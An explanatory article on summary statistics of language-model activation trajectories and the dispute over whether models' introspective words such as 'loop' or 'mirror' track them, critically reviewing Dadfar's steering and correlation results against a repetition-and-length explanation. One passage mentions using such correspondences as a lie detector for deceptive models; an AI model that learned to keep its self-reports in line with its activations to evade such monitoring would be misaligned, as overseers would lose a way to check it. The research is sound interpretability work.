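# Summary Statistics of Activation Trajectories and Model Self-Knowledge

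## Activation trajectories, their statistics, and self-knowledge

A large language model is a neural network that writes text piece by piece. As it writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which change with every piece of text. Researchers can record these changes and summarize them in a few coarse statistics that measure how much the activations fluctuate, how similar they are from one moment to the next, and whether they drift slowly or jump. Neuroscientists have long summarized recordings of brain activity this way, and some of the measures come from their field.

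Summary statistics of activations are now part of a dispute about model self-knowledge. *When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026) reported that the words models invent while examining their own processing match statistics of their activations. Do these statistics reflect computation that affects the model, or are they by-products that nothing in the process depends on? And could a model detect them in itself and report them?

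### How generation produces a trajectory

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model has a learned vector, an ordered list of numbers, for every token in its vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer, the standard design for language models, processes this vector. The vector is the starting value of a running total called the residual stream, which a stack of layers updates in turn. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the residual streams of earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both parts take the stream as input and add their results to it. After the last layer, a final step converts the resulting vector into a probability for every possible next token. The stream has hundreds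 of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

To generate text, software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again at the new position. Every run leaves one residual-stream vector per layer. Pick a layer, line up its vectors in the order of the tokens, and the result is an activation trajectory:

$$\mathbf{h}_1, \mathbf{h}_2, \dots, \mathbf{h}_T$$

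where T is the number of tokens and each vector has D components. Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, ran GPT-2-medium, a small model with D = 1,024, for 256 tokens at a time. A full trajectory at one layer of that model comes to 262,144 numbers. A summary statistic puts a single number in their place.

*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of trajectory. A "horizontal" trajectory runs from token to token at a fixed layer, and a "vertical" one follows a single token up through the layers. The same weights govern every step of a horizontal trajectory, whereas each step of a vertical one applies a new layer with its own weights. The statistics in dispute all come from horizontal trajectories, so time is measured in tokens. The resulting data are sparse by the standards of neuroscience.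 Ugail and Howard point out that an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of electrical activity at the scalp, takes 250 to 1,000 samples a second, while a transformer provides one per token.

An activation at one token can affect later tokens in two ways. It helps determine which token the software draws, and that token then becomes input like any other text. It can also act through attention, because higher layers at later tokens read from the residual streams of earlier ones. Only attention provides an internal route, meaning a causal path from an internal state to a report that does not pass through the text already written. This route runs only from lower layers to higher ones, so a vector at layer 5 can influence layer 6 and above at later tokens, but a vector at the last layer can influence later tokens only through the drawn token.

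### The statistics

Most of the figures in the dispute start from the activation norm, the length of the vector:

$$n_t = \lVert \mathbf{h}_t \rVert = \sqrt{h_{t,1}^2 + h_{t,2}^2 + \dots + h_{t,D}^2}$$

The norm ignores direction. In two dimensions, the vectors (3, 4), (4, 3) and (−3, −4) all have norm 5, though the last points opposite to the first. But the norm has the advantage of not depending on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with the matrices that read from and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Such a rotation changes the individual components but preserves every norm.

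From the series of norms Dadfar computes several figures per run. The maximum norm is the largest $n_t$. The standard deviation measures how far the norms typically stray from their mean $\bar n$:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(n_t-\bar n)^2}$$

Neither depends on the order of the tokens. Lag-1 autocorrelation does. It compares each norm with the one before it:

$$r_1 = \frac{\sum_{t=2}^{T}(n_t-\bar n)(n_{t-1}-\bar n)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(n_t-\bar n)^2}$$

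A value near 1 means that large norms tend to follow large ones and small norms tend to follow small ones. A value near 0 means that a norm has little or no linear relation to the one before it, and a negative value means that the norms tend to alternate between large and small.

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, use a richer autocorrelation that keeps the direction of the vectors. They shift and scale the activations so that the mean is zero and the average squared length is one, then take the average dot product of two vectors τ tokens apart:

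$$c(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[\boldsymbol{\phi}_{t-\tau}\cdot\boldsymbol{\phi}_{t}\right]$$

This quantity is large when the model keeps encoding the same content in the same direction. Before the first layer, it roughly measures how much more often the same token recurs than chance would predict. In deeper layers, it falls off more slowly with distance, which Cagnetta and Acevedo attribute to abstract features, such as a topic, that stay active over long stretches of text. The two autocorrelations can differ completely, since a trajectory might hold its direction while its length fluctuates, or its length might follow a regular pattern while its content keeps changing.

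Spectral power sorts the variation in a series by speed. A Fourier transform expresses the series as a sum of waves, and the power at k cycles per run is

$$P_k = \left|\sum_{t=1}^{T}(n_t-\bar n)\,e^{-2\pi i k t/T}\right|^2$$

Low-frequency spectral power is the sum of $P_k$ over the smallest values of k, which correspond to slow swings. Longer runs have a larger sum even when the swings are no stronger, so Dadfar also reports a value per token.

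Ugail and Howard work with single components of the residual stream, which they call channels by analogy with EEG electrodes. They record 32 from each of four layers, 128 in all. Their first measure, the Hurst exponent H, describes how correlations extend over longer and longer stretches, and they estimate it by detrended fluctuation analysis:

1. Subtract a channel's mean and form the running sum of what remains.
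2. Cut the running sum into windows of s tokens and fit a straight line in each.
3. Take the typical size of the deviations from those lines, F(s).
4. Repeat for several window lengths and find H from the relation $F(s) \propto s^{H}$.

An uncorrelated series has H = 0.5, so windows four times as long give deviations twice as large. Persistent series have higher values (at H = 0.7 the deviations grow about 2.6-fold), and series that tend to reverse themselves have lower ones. Waking brain activity typically has values between 0.6 and 0.8. Ugail and Howard analyze 256 tokens using windows of 4, 8, 16 and 32, so each exponent is the slope of a line fitted to four points.

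Metastability measures how much the synchrony between channels varies over time. Ugail and Howard first filter each channel to keep waves of roughly 7 to 20 tokens, a band they chose empirically and advise others to vary. The phase $\theta_i(t)$ is the point channel i has reached in its cycle at token t. Averaging over C channels gives the Kuramoto order parameter, and metastability is its standard deviation over time:

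$$R(t) = \left|\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}e^{i\theta_i(t)}\right|, \qquad M = \mathrm{std}_t\,[R(t)]$$

R is 1 when all channels are in phase and close to 0 when their phases are scattered. M is high if the channels keep moving in and out of phase, and low if they stay in phase or stay scattered. M is above zero even for independent channels, because scattered phases align slightly by chance. For 128 channels with independent random phases, the formula gives an M of about 0.041. Ugail and Howard report averages between 0.039 and 0.041 for their five experimental conditions.

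### The same values in two orders

Suppose eight successive tokens have the norms 10, 11, 12, 13, 12, 11, 10, 9. The mean is 11, so the deviations are −1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, and their squares add up to 12. The products of consecutive deviations add up to 6. The lag-1 autocorrelation is 6/12, or 0.50.

The same eight values could also come in the order 12, 9, 13, 10, 12, 10, 11, 11. The squared deviations from the mean would still add up to 12, but the products of neighbouring deviations would add up to −10, giving an autocorrelation of −0.83.

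| | Smooth order | Jagged order |
|---|---|---|
| Mean norm | 11 | 11 |
| Standard deviation | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Maximum norm | 13 | 13 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.50 | −0.83 |
| Share of variance in the slowest wave (one cycle in eight tokens) | 97% | under 1% |

Dadfar uses the Pearson form of the correlation, which takes separate means and standard deviations for the first seven and the last seven values. It gives 0.64 and −0.88 here. The difference between the two formulas shrinks as the series gets longer and hardly matters over thousands of tokens.

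Autocorrelation and spectral power therefore carry information about sequence that the mean and the spread lack. Findings about the two are not independent, because a series dominated by slow waves will have a high lag-1 autocorrelation almost automatically. A vast number of different trajectories also share any given value, so an autocorrelation of 0.50 could come from a model writing a proof or a recipe.

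### What counts as an introspective report

A model might write that its processing is going round in circles when the lag-1 autocorrelation of its activation norms is in fact high. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for whether a report like this counts as introspection.

Accuracy requires that the description be true. Models often fail here already, for instance by claiming knowledge they lack.

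A description is grounded only if it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer because it learned the phrase in training, without inspecting its own architecture.

Internality rules out reports that a model bases on its own earlier output. In Lindsey's example, a model notices its strange answers in previous turns and concludes that someone has jailbroken it, that is, tricked it past its safety training. The model that describes itself as going round in circles may fail this test too, because if its text has become repetitive, it can learn that by reading the text.

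Metacognitive representation is the most demanding criterion. The model must register the fact about its state before or while reporting it. If a model is asked what it is thinking about while neurons that push it towards the word "love" are stimulated, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because of the stimulation, without recognizing its state until the sentence is complete. Lindsey injects the activation pattern of a concept and asks the model whether it notices anything unusual, but these experiments provide only indirect evidence of metacognitive representations.

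A related idea from the philosophy of mind is privileged access. A person knows that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) defines a model as having strict privileged access to a quantity if the model can recover it because its internal states encode it, but an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably do so.

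Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, instead define introspection by comparison with what a third party could learn. It must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process that is available to a third party and uses the same amount of computation or less. For example, suppose an experimenter takes a sleeper's temperature, and the sleeper wakes, reads the thermometer and reports a fever. The report is true and was caused by the fever, but anyone else could have read the thermometer too. Song and colleagues found that language models likewise showed no privileged access to their sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly each token is drawn. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always said their temperature was high, whatever it was, and they judged their own temperature no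 better than that of other models.

These definitions are hard to apply to activation statistics. In an ordinary run, the tokens and the model's weights determine the activations completely, apart from rounding, so anyone with a copy of the model can feed it the same text and measure the autocorrelation exactly. Aoki and colleagues' observer has only the text, so a model could still have privileged access in their sense. Privileged access is hard to establish under Song and colleagues' definition, because running a copy over the text once more takes little computation. The text and weights fail to determine the activations only when an experimenter changes the activations directly, for example by steering (adding a chosen vector to them while the model runs).

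Even a model that clearly had privileged access might not meet Lindsey's last criterion. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient for introspection in a strong sense. Their counterexample is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of a state passes a threshold. The rule could detect interventions reliably, through a direct causal path, but nothing in it represents the state as a state of the system. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

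### Three questions about a statistic

To test whether a statistic reflects a particular computation, researchers compare it with the same statistic from a null model, a simple process that lacks that computation. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares the activations of two language models with an artificial stationary signal, meaning one whose statistical properties do not change with position. The autocorrelation of the real activations changed markedly over the course of a text, while that of the artificial signal barely changed. A context of 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in an activation vector. A stationary process therefore cannot mimic the activations, but a process that simply inherited the text's changing topics might.

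The interpretation of autocorrelation depends heavily on the choice of null model. Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the token positions within each sequence, much as in the eight-token example. This removed the part of the autocorrelation that depends on token order, but the rest remained because each text has its own average activation, which all its tokens share. A high autocorrelation at long distances may therefore come partly from token order and partly from the tokens belonging to the same text.

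The statistic may be a regular pattern that has no effect on what the network does later. There is a specific reason to suspect this of the norm, because many models normalise the residual stream before each attention or MLP layer. Jaca and colleagues analyse the common version, RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, a fixed multiple of the norm. Doubling every component therefore leaves the result unchanged. The norm still has some influence, since a contribution of a given size changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. But this effect depends only on the norm at a single token. For the network to use the autocorrelation, something in it would have to depend on how the norms of neighbouring tokens compare.

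One way to test whether a model depends on a statistic is to change the statistic, hold as much else fixed as possible, and see whether behaviour changes. Cagnetta and Acevedo instead removed features and measured the effect on the statistic. Removing a single long-lasting feature from the activations of five models lowered the autocorrelation by between 3% and 13%, while removing a briefly active feature lowered it by less than 1%. This shows that the autocorrelation comes partly from long-lasting features. A model could depend heavily on such features, and therefore on the topic of its text, without depending on the autocorrelation they produce.

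Accurate reports of a statistic are not enough to show that the model can read it, because the reports may rely on signals that are correlated with the statistic but causally unrelated to it. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this "causal bypass" in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They check for it by overwriting an internal value, such as the activation of one neuron, and seeing whether the report changes to match. A statistic of a whole trajectory is harder for a model to read than one neuron's activation, because some part of the network would first have to gather and combine information from many token positions.

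A model might be able to report a by-product of its computation but not a quantity the computation depends on. Similarly, a person can hear their stomach rumble, although digestion doesn't use the sound, but cannot sense the enzymes that digestion needs.

### Four views

Dadfar holds that the words a model uses when examining itself track real features of its processing, but grants that this correspondence is not yet self-knowledge. A deflationary reply is that long and repetitive text raises both the count of certain words and the value of certain statistics, so the two correlate without any introspection. Ugail and Howard treat the statistics as signs for an outside observer, who may be able to distinguish modes of operation whether or not the model has access to the statistics. The remaining view, from the philosophy of introspection, is that a thinker can introspect its thoughts but not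 the physical quantities that carry them. If so, a model could not introspect the autocorrelation of its activations, just as a person cannot introspect the firing rates of their neurons.

Some of these positions are compatible. For example, the statistics could be useful to an engineer with a recording of the activations even if repetitive text explains why they match the model's words. The sharpest conflict is between Dadfar's reading of the correlations and the deflationary one.

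## The claim that models' words track their activation dynamics

Dadfar claims that certain prompts put a model into a distinct mode of self-examination, which corresponds to a direction in its activations. Dadfar also claims that the model's choice of words tracks the statistics of its activation trajectory only in this mode. For instance, runs in this mode with more words like "loop" should have higher autocorrelation.

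### The prompt and its framings

Dadfar asks a model "What are you?" and tells it to write 1,000 numbered observations of its own processing in a single response. He calls each observation a "pull". In one run, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B named its fourth pull "Pulse" and described "a gentle, rhythmic hum of internal processing".

The neutral framing of the prompt leaves open whether the model has any inner experience. The deflationary framing describes the model as "definitely just statistical pattern-matching with no interiority whatsoever". Dadfar first compared the two framings on three commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Thinking, and classified the word on which each run ended. All 34 neutral runs ended on an experiential word such as "wondering" or "unfolding". Of 37 deflationary runs, 91% ended on a mechanical word, often "process". In ten further runs, he asked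 for numbered descriptions of a forest at dawn. The descriptions included moss and dew but no introspective vocabulary, so the numbered format alone does not produce it.

An earlier experiment found a similarly sharp effect with a different prompt. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) instructed seven models to keep their focus on focus itself, then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. Six of the seven claimed an experience in 66% to 100% of trials, but almost never did so after writing a cumulative history of Rome or generating ideas about consciousness. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, claimed one in every trial even with no preparation. The self-directed prompt therefore changed what most of these models wrote in a way that a long task or the topic of consciousness did not, which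 supports the idea of a distinct mode, at least in the text.

Commercial models do not expose their activations, so Dadfar tested the second claim on Llama 3.1 and on Qwen 2.5 32B, a model from Alibaba, whose weights anyone can download. He sorted the introspective vocabulary into families and counted how often each family occurred in a run:

- "Loop" also covers recursive, circular, iteration and cyclical.
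- "Surge" covers intensify, crescendo, amplify and spike.
- "Shimmer" covers flicker, glimmer and waver.
- For Qwen, "mirror" includes reflect and reflection, "expand" includes widen, broaden and stretch, and "resonance" includes echo, reverberate and vibrate.

The counts are raw totals, not adjusted for the length of the run. Dadfar thinks deeper introspection makes a model write more text and use more introspective words, so adjusting for length would remove part of the effect he is looking for.

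### The "glint" direction

To find a direction for self-examination, Dadfar compared the last-layer activations for the word "glint" when the model was examining itself and when it was describing an external object. Within each context, the activations pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.96 and 0.97. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.) Between the two contexts, the similarity fell to 0.53. The contrast between the two sets of activations gives the direction. Since the word is the same in both, the contrast must come from the context.

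Dadfar also measured how far activations extended along the direction for 40 prompts not used to extract it, half of them introspective. The direction separated the two halves, whose means were 4.27 standard deviations apart (an effect size called Cohen's d). The only prompt in the overlap was about CPU architecture and used the word "processing" a lot, so the direction may partly reflect vocabulary.

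He then added the direction to the activations while the model answered the self-examination prompt, trying one layer at a time. In Llama 70B, this worked best at layer 5 of 80, where it raised the density of introspective words about eight times as much as at the next-best layer. In the 8-billion-parameter version, it worked best at layer 2 of 32, the same relative depth, but the effect was only 1.5 times that at the next-best layer. Because these layers are early, there are many later layers in which an internal route could operate.

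It is less clear what a direction from the last layer means at layer 5. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) compared steering vectors trained for different layers to improve reasoning. By the time the change from an early vector had propagated to a later layer, it was nearly perpendicular to that layer's own vector. Steering at the last layer also produced a qualitatively different shift. The same vector could therefore play different roles at the end of the network and near the start. Dadfar's results show that adding the last-layer direction at layer 5 has an effect, but not whether the model itself uses that direction there to represent self-examination.

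The main steering experiment used 200 runs of Llama 70B, 50 for each combination of framing and steering. The table gives the average density of introspective words.

| Framing | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 13.84 | 16.59 |
| Deflationary | 10.50 | 13.55 |

Across both framings, steering had an effect of d = 0.59. The neutral comparison excludes nine runs that fell into endless repetition, since repeating an introspective word would inflate the count. The effect also seems specific, because steering left the density of mechanical words unchanged and introduced almost no introspective words on unrelated tasks such as writing a recipe or explaining photosynthesis. In the smaller Llama, five random directions produced only third-person analysis, while the real direction produced first-person descriptions of hesitation and discomfort.

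The framing had about twice the effect of the steering. Unsteered runs under the deflationary prompt had a lower density than neutral runs (d = −1.17). Dadfar proposes that a "permission gate" controls how much introspective content reaches the output, and that the deflationary framing partly closes it. As support, he notes that in deflationary runs the commercial models sometimes began an experiential description and then corrected themselves mid-sentence, two or three times per hundred pulls. But the models may have been following instructions. The deflationary prompt supplies a mechanical vocabulary and presents it as applicable to the model, and a model trained to go along with its prompt would use that vocabulary whether or not it had anything to suppress.

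### Which words went with which statistics

Dadfar looked for correlations in three sets of runs: 50 unsteered runs of Llama 70B, 70 pairs of steered and unsteered runs of the same model, and 50 unsteered runs of Qwen. He measured activations at layer 5 in Llama and at layer 8 of 64 in Qwen. Each data point consists of a word count and the value of a statistic for one run or pair of runs.

| Model | Word family | Statistic | r in self-examination | r in descriptive text |
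|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | loop | lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Llama 70B | surge | maximum norm | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Llama 70B, paired runs | shimmer | standard deviation of norms | 0.36 | none given |
| Qwen 32B | mirror | low-frequency spectral power | 0.62 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 32B | expand | low-frequency spectral power | 0.58 | −0.14 |
| Qwen 32B | resonance | maximum norm | 0.54 | 0.16 |

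A correlation of 0.44 means the "loop" count accounts for about 19% of the variation in autocorrelation between runs. The "mirror" count accounts for 38% of the variation in spectral power. If there were no relationship, correlations this large would be rare in samples of 50 (p = 0.002 for "loop", and below 0.0001 for each of the Qwen pairs). All five correlations from unsteered runs stayed significant when Dadfar removed outliers, and again when he compared only the rank order of the runs. The lowest correlation in these checks was 0.30.

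Llama used "shimmer" words only under steering, so Dadfar tested them differently, comparing each steered run with an unsteered partner. The change in "shimmer" words correlated with the change in the variability of the norms. Most pairs showed little or no change in "shimmer" words, so the correlation depends on a minority of pairs, although removing outliers raised it to 0.43.

Dadfar writes that this "closes the causal loop", because steering increases the variability and the increase in variability predicts the increase in "shimmer" words. However, steering might make the model's norms more uneven and separately push the model towards words like "flicker". To show that the words depend on the variability, an experimenter would have to change the variability without adding a vector that also changes the vocabulary.

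### What the three controls removed

The most important control for the argument tests the same words in descriptive texts, with 25 texts per word family. Dadfar had Llama write about roller coasters, knitting, feedback systems and other subjects that call for "loop" words, and about ocean waves, electrical systems and crowds to elicit "surge" words. Qwen wrote about reflections in lakes, growing cities and ringing bells. Llama's descriptive texts averaged 39 "loop" words each, compared with 4.4 in a self-examination run, yet the correlation between "loop" words and autocorrelation disappeared. All three Qwen correlations were also no longer significant.

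"Surge" failed this control. Its correlation with the maximum norm was higher in descriptive texts (0.60) than in self-examination (0.44), and correcting for text length barely changed it. Dadfar therefore attributes the correlation to a general link between intense subject matter and large activations, and does not count it as evidence about introspection. His discussion lists "shimmer" among the words whose correlations disappear in descriptive text, but his descriptive results for Llama cover only "loop" and "surge".

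In the second control, Dadfar correlated ten common words, including "the", "and" and "question", with five statistics in the Llama runs. Sixteen of the 50 correlations reached nominal significance, where chance would produce two or three. Most of the significant ones involved raw spectral power, and "the" had a correlation of 0.65 with it, higher than any introspective word. The obvious explanation is that longer text raises both. For autocorrelation, the highest correlation among the common words was 0.40, for "pull", and the rest were below 0.32. The correlation for "loop" was only slightly higher than for "pull", at 0.44. "Pull" is the prompt's term for one numbered observation, and Dadfar sets it aside as a word that tracks the output by design.

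The third control, spectral power per token, follows from the second and eliminated two candidates. In Qwen, the correlation between "resonance" and mid-frequency power dropped from 0.45 to −0.04 when power was divided by the number of tokens. In Llama, a "pulse" family's weak correlation with low-frequency power (0.29) fell just short of significance. The correlations for "mirror" and "expand" barely changed, at 0.60 and 0.59, while those for the common words in Qwen dropped below 0.13.

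### The inference to self-examination

Dadfar concludes from these results that the link is specific to self-referential processing, since it holds only when the model is writing about itself. If "loop" words raised the autocorrelation merely by being in the text, a text with nine times as many should show the effect at least as clearly. If the link came from word meanings learned in training, it should also hold in writing about roller coasters. He also points out that Llama and Qwen, which come from different developers and training data, show the same contrast between self-examination and description.

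To show that a correlation is specific to self-examination, it must differ reliably from the correlation in descriptive texts. It isn't enough for one to be significant and the other not. The standard test finds a reliable difference for "mirror" and "expand" (p of about 0.002 for each), but not for "loop" (about 0.10) or "resonance" (about 0.09). With only 25 descriptive texts, the 95% confidence interval around the "loop" correlation of 0.05 runs from about −0.35 to 0.44, which includes the value found in self-examination. The best-known result in the paper therefore has weaker support for its specificity than the Qwen results do.

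The two conditions also differ in format, not just subject. A self-examination run is a very long numbered list of short observations, while the descriptive example that Dadfar prints is ordinary essay prose about roller coasters. The forest prompt would have been a closer match, because it keeps the numbered format and changes only the subject, but he ran it on a commercial model to test the vocabulary and so has no activations for it. Recording Llama's activations while it writes a thousand numbered observations about roller coasters would separate the effect of the subject from that of the format.

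The two models agree only loosely. Both use "loop", "shimmer" and "resonance" when they examine themselves, but different pairs of word and statistic reached significance in each. "Loop" and autocorrelation, the pair with the most natural interpretation, is not among Qwen's significant pairs. Dadfar takes this to mean that each architecture develops its own vocabulary for its own dynamics. This is possible, but it makes the hypothesis much easier to satisfy, since almost any word could then go with almost any statistic. A model might well call repetitive processing a loop, but it is harder to see why slow swings in activation norm should make it talk about mirrors.

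How much this matters depends on how many pairs Dadfar could have chosen from. He says he specified nine tests in advance, and all nine stay significant after a standard correction for multiple testing. But he did not pre-register them, and they do not include the two candidates that the per-token correction eliminated. He also gives two accounts of where the word families came from. In one, he took them from the earlier study of commercial models, before he had any activation data. In the other, he got them by clustering the terms that Llama and Qwen produced.

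### Similar norms and similar vectors

Dadfar sometimes describes the autocorrelation result as a finding about vectors, writing that the activation vectors at successive tokens are "more self-similar" when a run has more "loop" words. But his statistic correlates the vectors' norms, which measure length, not direction. The result therefore supports a narrower claim, that the activation vector's length tends to change more gradually from token to token in runs with more "loop" words.

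Nor does a high lag-1 autocorrelation indicate a loop. If the norms repeat in a regular wave with a period of p tokens, the lag-1 autocorrelation of a long run is

$$r_1 = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{p}\right)$$

A wave that repeats every 20 tokens has an autocorrelation of 0.95, one that repeats every four tokens has 0, and a model that alternates between two states has −1, so the shortest loop has the lowest possible value. Norms that climb steadily through a run have a high autocorrelation even though they never return to an earlier value. A measure of looping would have to compare whole vectors at many different numbers of tokens apart and look for a distance at which they repeat. Without such a measure, the match between the word "loop" and the statistic is partly a matter of interpretation.

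### What Dadfar leaves open

Dadfar writes in his list of limitations that "correspondence is not self-knowledge". He accepts that some self-monitoring process could produce accurate reports in the right context without anything like awareness or understanding, and he does not claim that models know what they are doing. He acknowledges that the Qwen evidence is only correlational, because he did not extract a direction from Qwen or steer it. All the 70B runs used a version of the model compressed to four bits per weight, and he has not checked whether the correlations hold at full precision.

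His wording became more cautious just before release. In an abstract dated 9 February 2026, he wrote that self-reports can "provide veridical information" about internal states and that Llama contains a self-referential "circuit". In the next day's version, he wrote that the reports "reliably track" internal states and called the circuit a direction. He was bolder in *vocabulary activation interpretability*, his funding request from the same week, where he proposed live monitoring of models and suggested that the correspondence might serve as a lie detector if deceptive models cannot keep their self-reports in line with their activations. He also conceded there that the pairs may be "flukes" and made a pre-registered replication the first task. Someone else attempted a replication first, and *Replication Data* (2026), published that March, reports that the correspondence did not survive length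 correction or validation across models.

Dadfar names a stronger test that he did not carry out. All his correlations compare whole runs, so they show that runs with many "loop" words tend to have high autocorrelation, but not that the autocorrelation is high at the point where the model writes "loop". If some runs settle into a monotonous pattern and others stay varied, the monotonous runs could have both more "loop" words and higher autocorrelation, even if the words were scattered at random within each run. One could check this by computing the autocorrelation in a window of perhaps 100 tokens before each "loop" word and comparing it with windows elsewhere in the same run. Each window's estimate would have an error of around 0.1, but 50 runs with an average of 4.4 "loop" words would supply about 220 windows. If the model is monitoring its own processing as it writes, the windows before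 the "loop" words should have higher autocorrelation.

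## The reply that long and repetitive text explains the correlations

Dadfar's correlations could arise even if models have no access to their own activations. A model that writes a very long list of short observations tends to repeat itself. If it repeats an observation containing the word "loop", the count of "loop" words goes up. Similar text also produces similar activations, which may raise their autocorrelation. Runs with more repetition would then have both more "loop" words and higher autocorrelation.

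### The failed replication

*Replication Data*, published on 20 March 2026, about five weeks after Dadfar's paper, favours an explanation of this kind. It confirms that two patterns in the models' behaviour are reproducible. The first is the limit cycle, a closed path that a system settles into and keeps retracing. A language model in a limit cycle writes the same phrase or series of phrases over and over. The second is that the model uses fewer different words the longer it writes. *Replication Data* attributes both patterns to extended generation, so a long text on any subject should show them.

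The deposit holds 1.3 GB of data and code, but its public description doesn't include model names, sample sizes or correlations. It also doesn't define the two checks that the correspondence failed, length correction and cross-model validation. Length correction could mean dividing the word counts by the number of tokens or holding length constant statistically, and the two can give different results. Failing cross-model validation could mean that Llama's pairs of word and statistic don't hold in another model. That would do little to weaken Dadfar's claim, since Dadfar expects each architecture to have its own pairs. It could also mean that no model showed any reliable pair in new runs, which would be far more damaging.

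Dadfar defended the claim in a forum comment under the name ZackDadfar when the paper had just come out. He argued that a systematic match between words and activations is "harder to explain as pure noise". He did not mention the replication. Ruling out noise does not rule out a common cause, which also produces a systematic correlation that other researchers could reproduce.

### From repeated text to repeated activations

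The account has several steps, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

First, the text has to start repeating, after which repetition tends to reinforce itself. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that repeating the sentence "Answer is A" in a model's input raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. A single recurring token was enough to start the effect. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found the effect to be stronger for sentences that were probable before any repetition. A model's own sentences are often probable, because sampling tends to pick probable tokens. Dadfar's prompt also calls for 1,000 numbered items, so the format supplies recurring tokens from the second item on.

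According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), severe looping has returned in models trained to reason at length, while several models trained only to follow instructions loop little. Dadfar's Llama and Qwen models belong to the second group. But some of his runs looped, including the nine steered runs, each over 10,000 characters long, that he excluded from his comparison of word densities.

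The repeated text must also produce repeated activations. When a phrase recurs, the current token and its recent context are the same as before, so the activation vector should be similar. *Breaking the Loop* (2025) measured this in six open models from the Llama and Gemma families, using 1,200 repetitive outputs and a comparison set of ordinary ones. For each token, the experimenters recorded which neurons in the MLP layers were active, then found the other token in the same text with the most similar pattern. In ordinary text, the best match agreed on about 85% of neurons. In repetitive text, agreement peaked above 95%.

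In *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues studied repetition in 23 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. They selected the neurons that best distinguished repetitive from ordinary text and used them to plot activation trajectories in a few dimensions. In a representative example, the trajectory moved into a separate region when the repetition began and stayed there. The choice of neurons partly explains the separation, but it did not require the trajectory to stay in that region.

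The last step in the reply is that repetition raises the word counts. A model that keeps repeating an observation containing the word "recursive" adds one to the "loop" total each time. Llama averaged 4.4 "loop" words per run, and the run that Dadfar prints as an example of high autocorrelation has 11. One phrase repeated seven times would account for the difference. However, a few extreme runs cannot explain the whole result, because the correlation between "loop" and autocorrelation was still 0.38 after Dadfar removed outliers. For the reply to hold, milder repetition would also have to vary across many of the 50 runs.

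### How repetition could raise the autocorrelation of norms

This account does not explain why repetition would raise the lag-1 autocorrelation, which measures how similar neighbouring norms are. Repeating a 20-token phrase makes each norm similar to the one 20 tokens earlier, but it need not make neighbouring norms more alike.

A lasting change in the average norm could fill the gap. Suppose that the first half of a run is varied and the second half repetitive, and that within each half the norms fluctuate independently with standard deviation s. If the average norm differs by d between the halves, the lag-1 autocorrelation of the whole run is approximately

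$$r_1 \approx \frac{d^2/4}{s^2 + d^2/4}$$

The autocorrelation is 0.2 when d equals s and 0.5 when d is twice as large, even though neighbouring norms within each half are unrelated. The trajectories Wang and colleagues plotted make such a change plausible, but separate regions of activation space can have the same average norm.

A gradual drift in the norms would have a similar effect, and the effect would grow with the length of the run. If the norms rise by the same small amount at every token, the drift contributes four times as much variance to a run that is twice as long. If drift alone gave a run an autocorrelation of 0.2, a run twice as long would have an autocorrelation of 0.5. Longer runs also have more words of every kind, so drift could produce the correlation without any repetition. One could check whether Llama's norms shift or drift in these ways with the scripts Dadfar has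 published for recording activations token by token.

Length and repetition are also hard to separate. *Breaking the Loop* found that in Llama2-7b-chat, the similarity between next-token probabilities at different positions rose with output length (R² = 0.65). Much of this relationship probably comes from the difference between ordinary outputs and a distinct group of very long, repetitive ones.

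### Dadfar's reply about length

Dadfar does not adjust the word counts for length because he thinks deeper self-examination makes a model write more. Even if he is right, the longer text would have more "loop" words, and drift could give its activations a higher autocorrelation. The two would then correlate only through length, and we could learn no more about the activations from the number of "loop" words than from the total number of words. He is also inconsistent, since he does adjust spectral power for length.

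His other argument is that if length caused the link between "loop" words and autocorrelation, the link should also have appeared in the descriptive texts, which were longer than the self-examination runs. But however long those texts were on average, length could not have produced a correlation among them if all 25 were about equally long.

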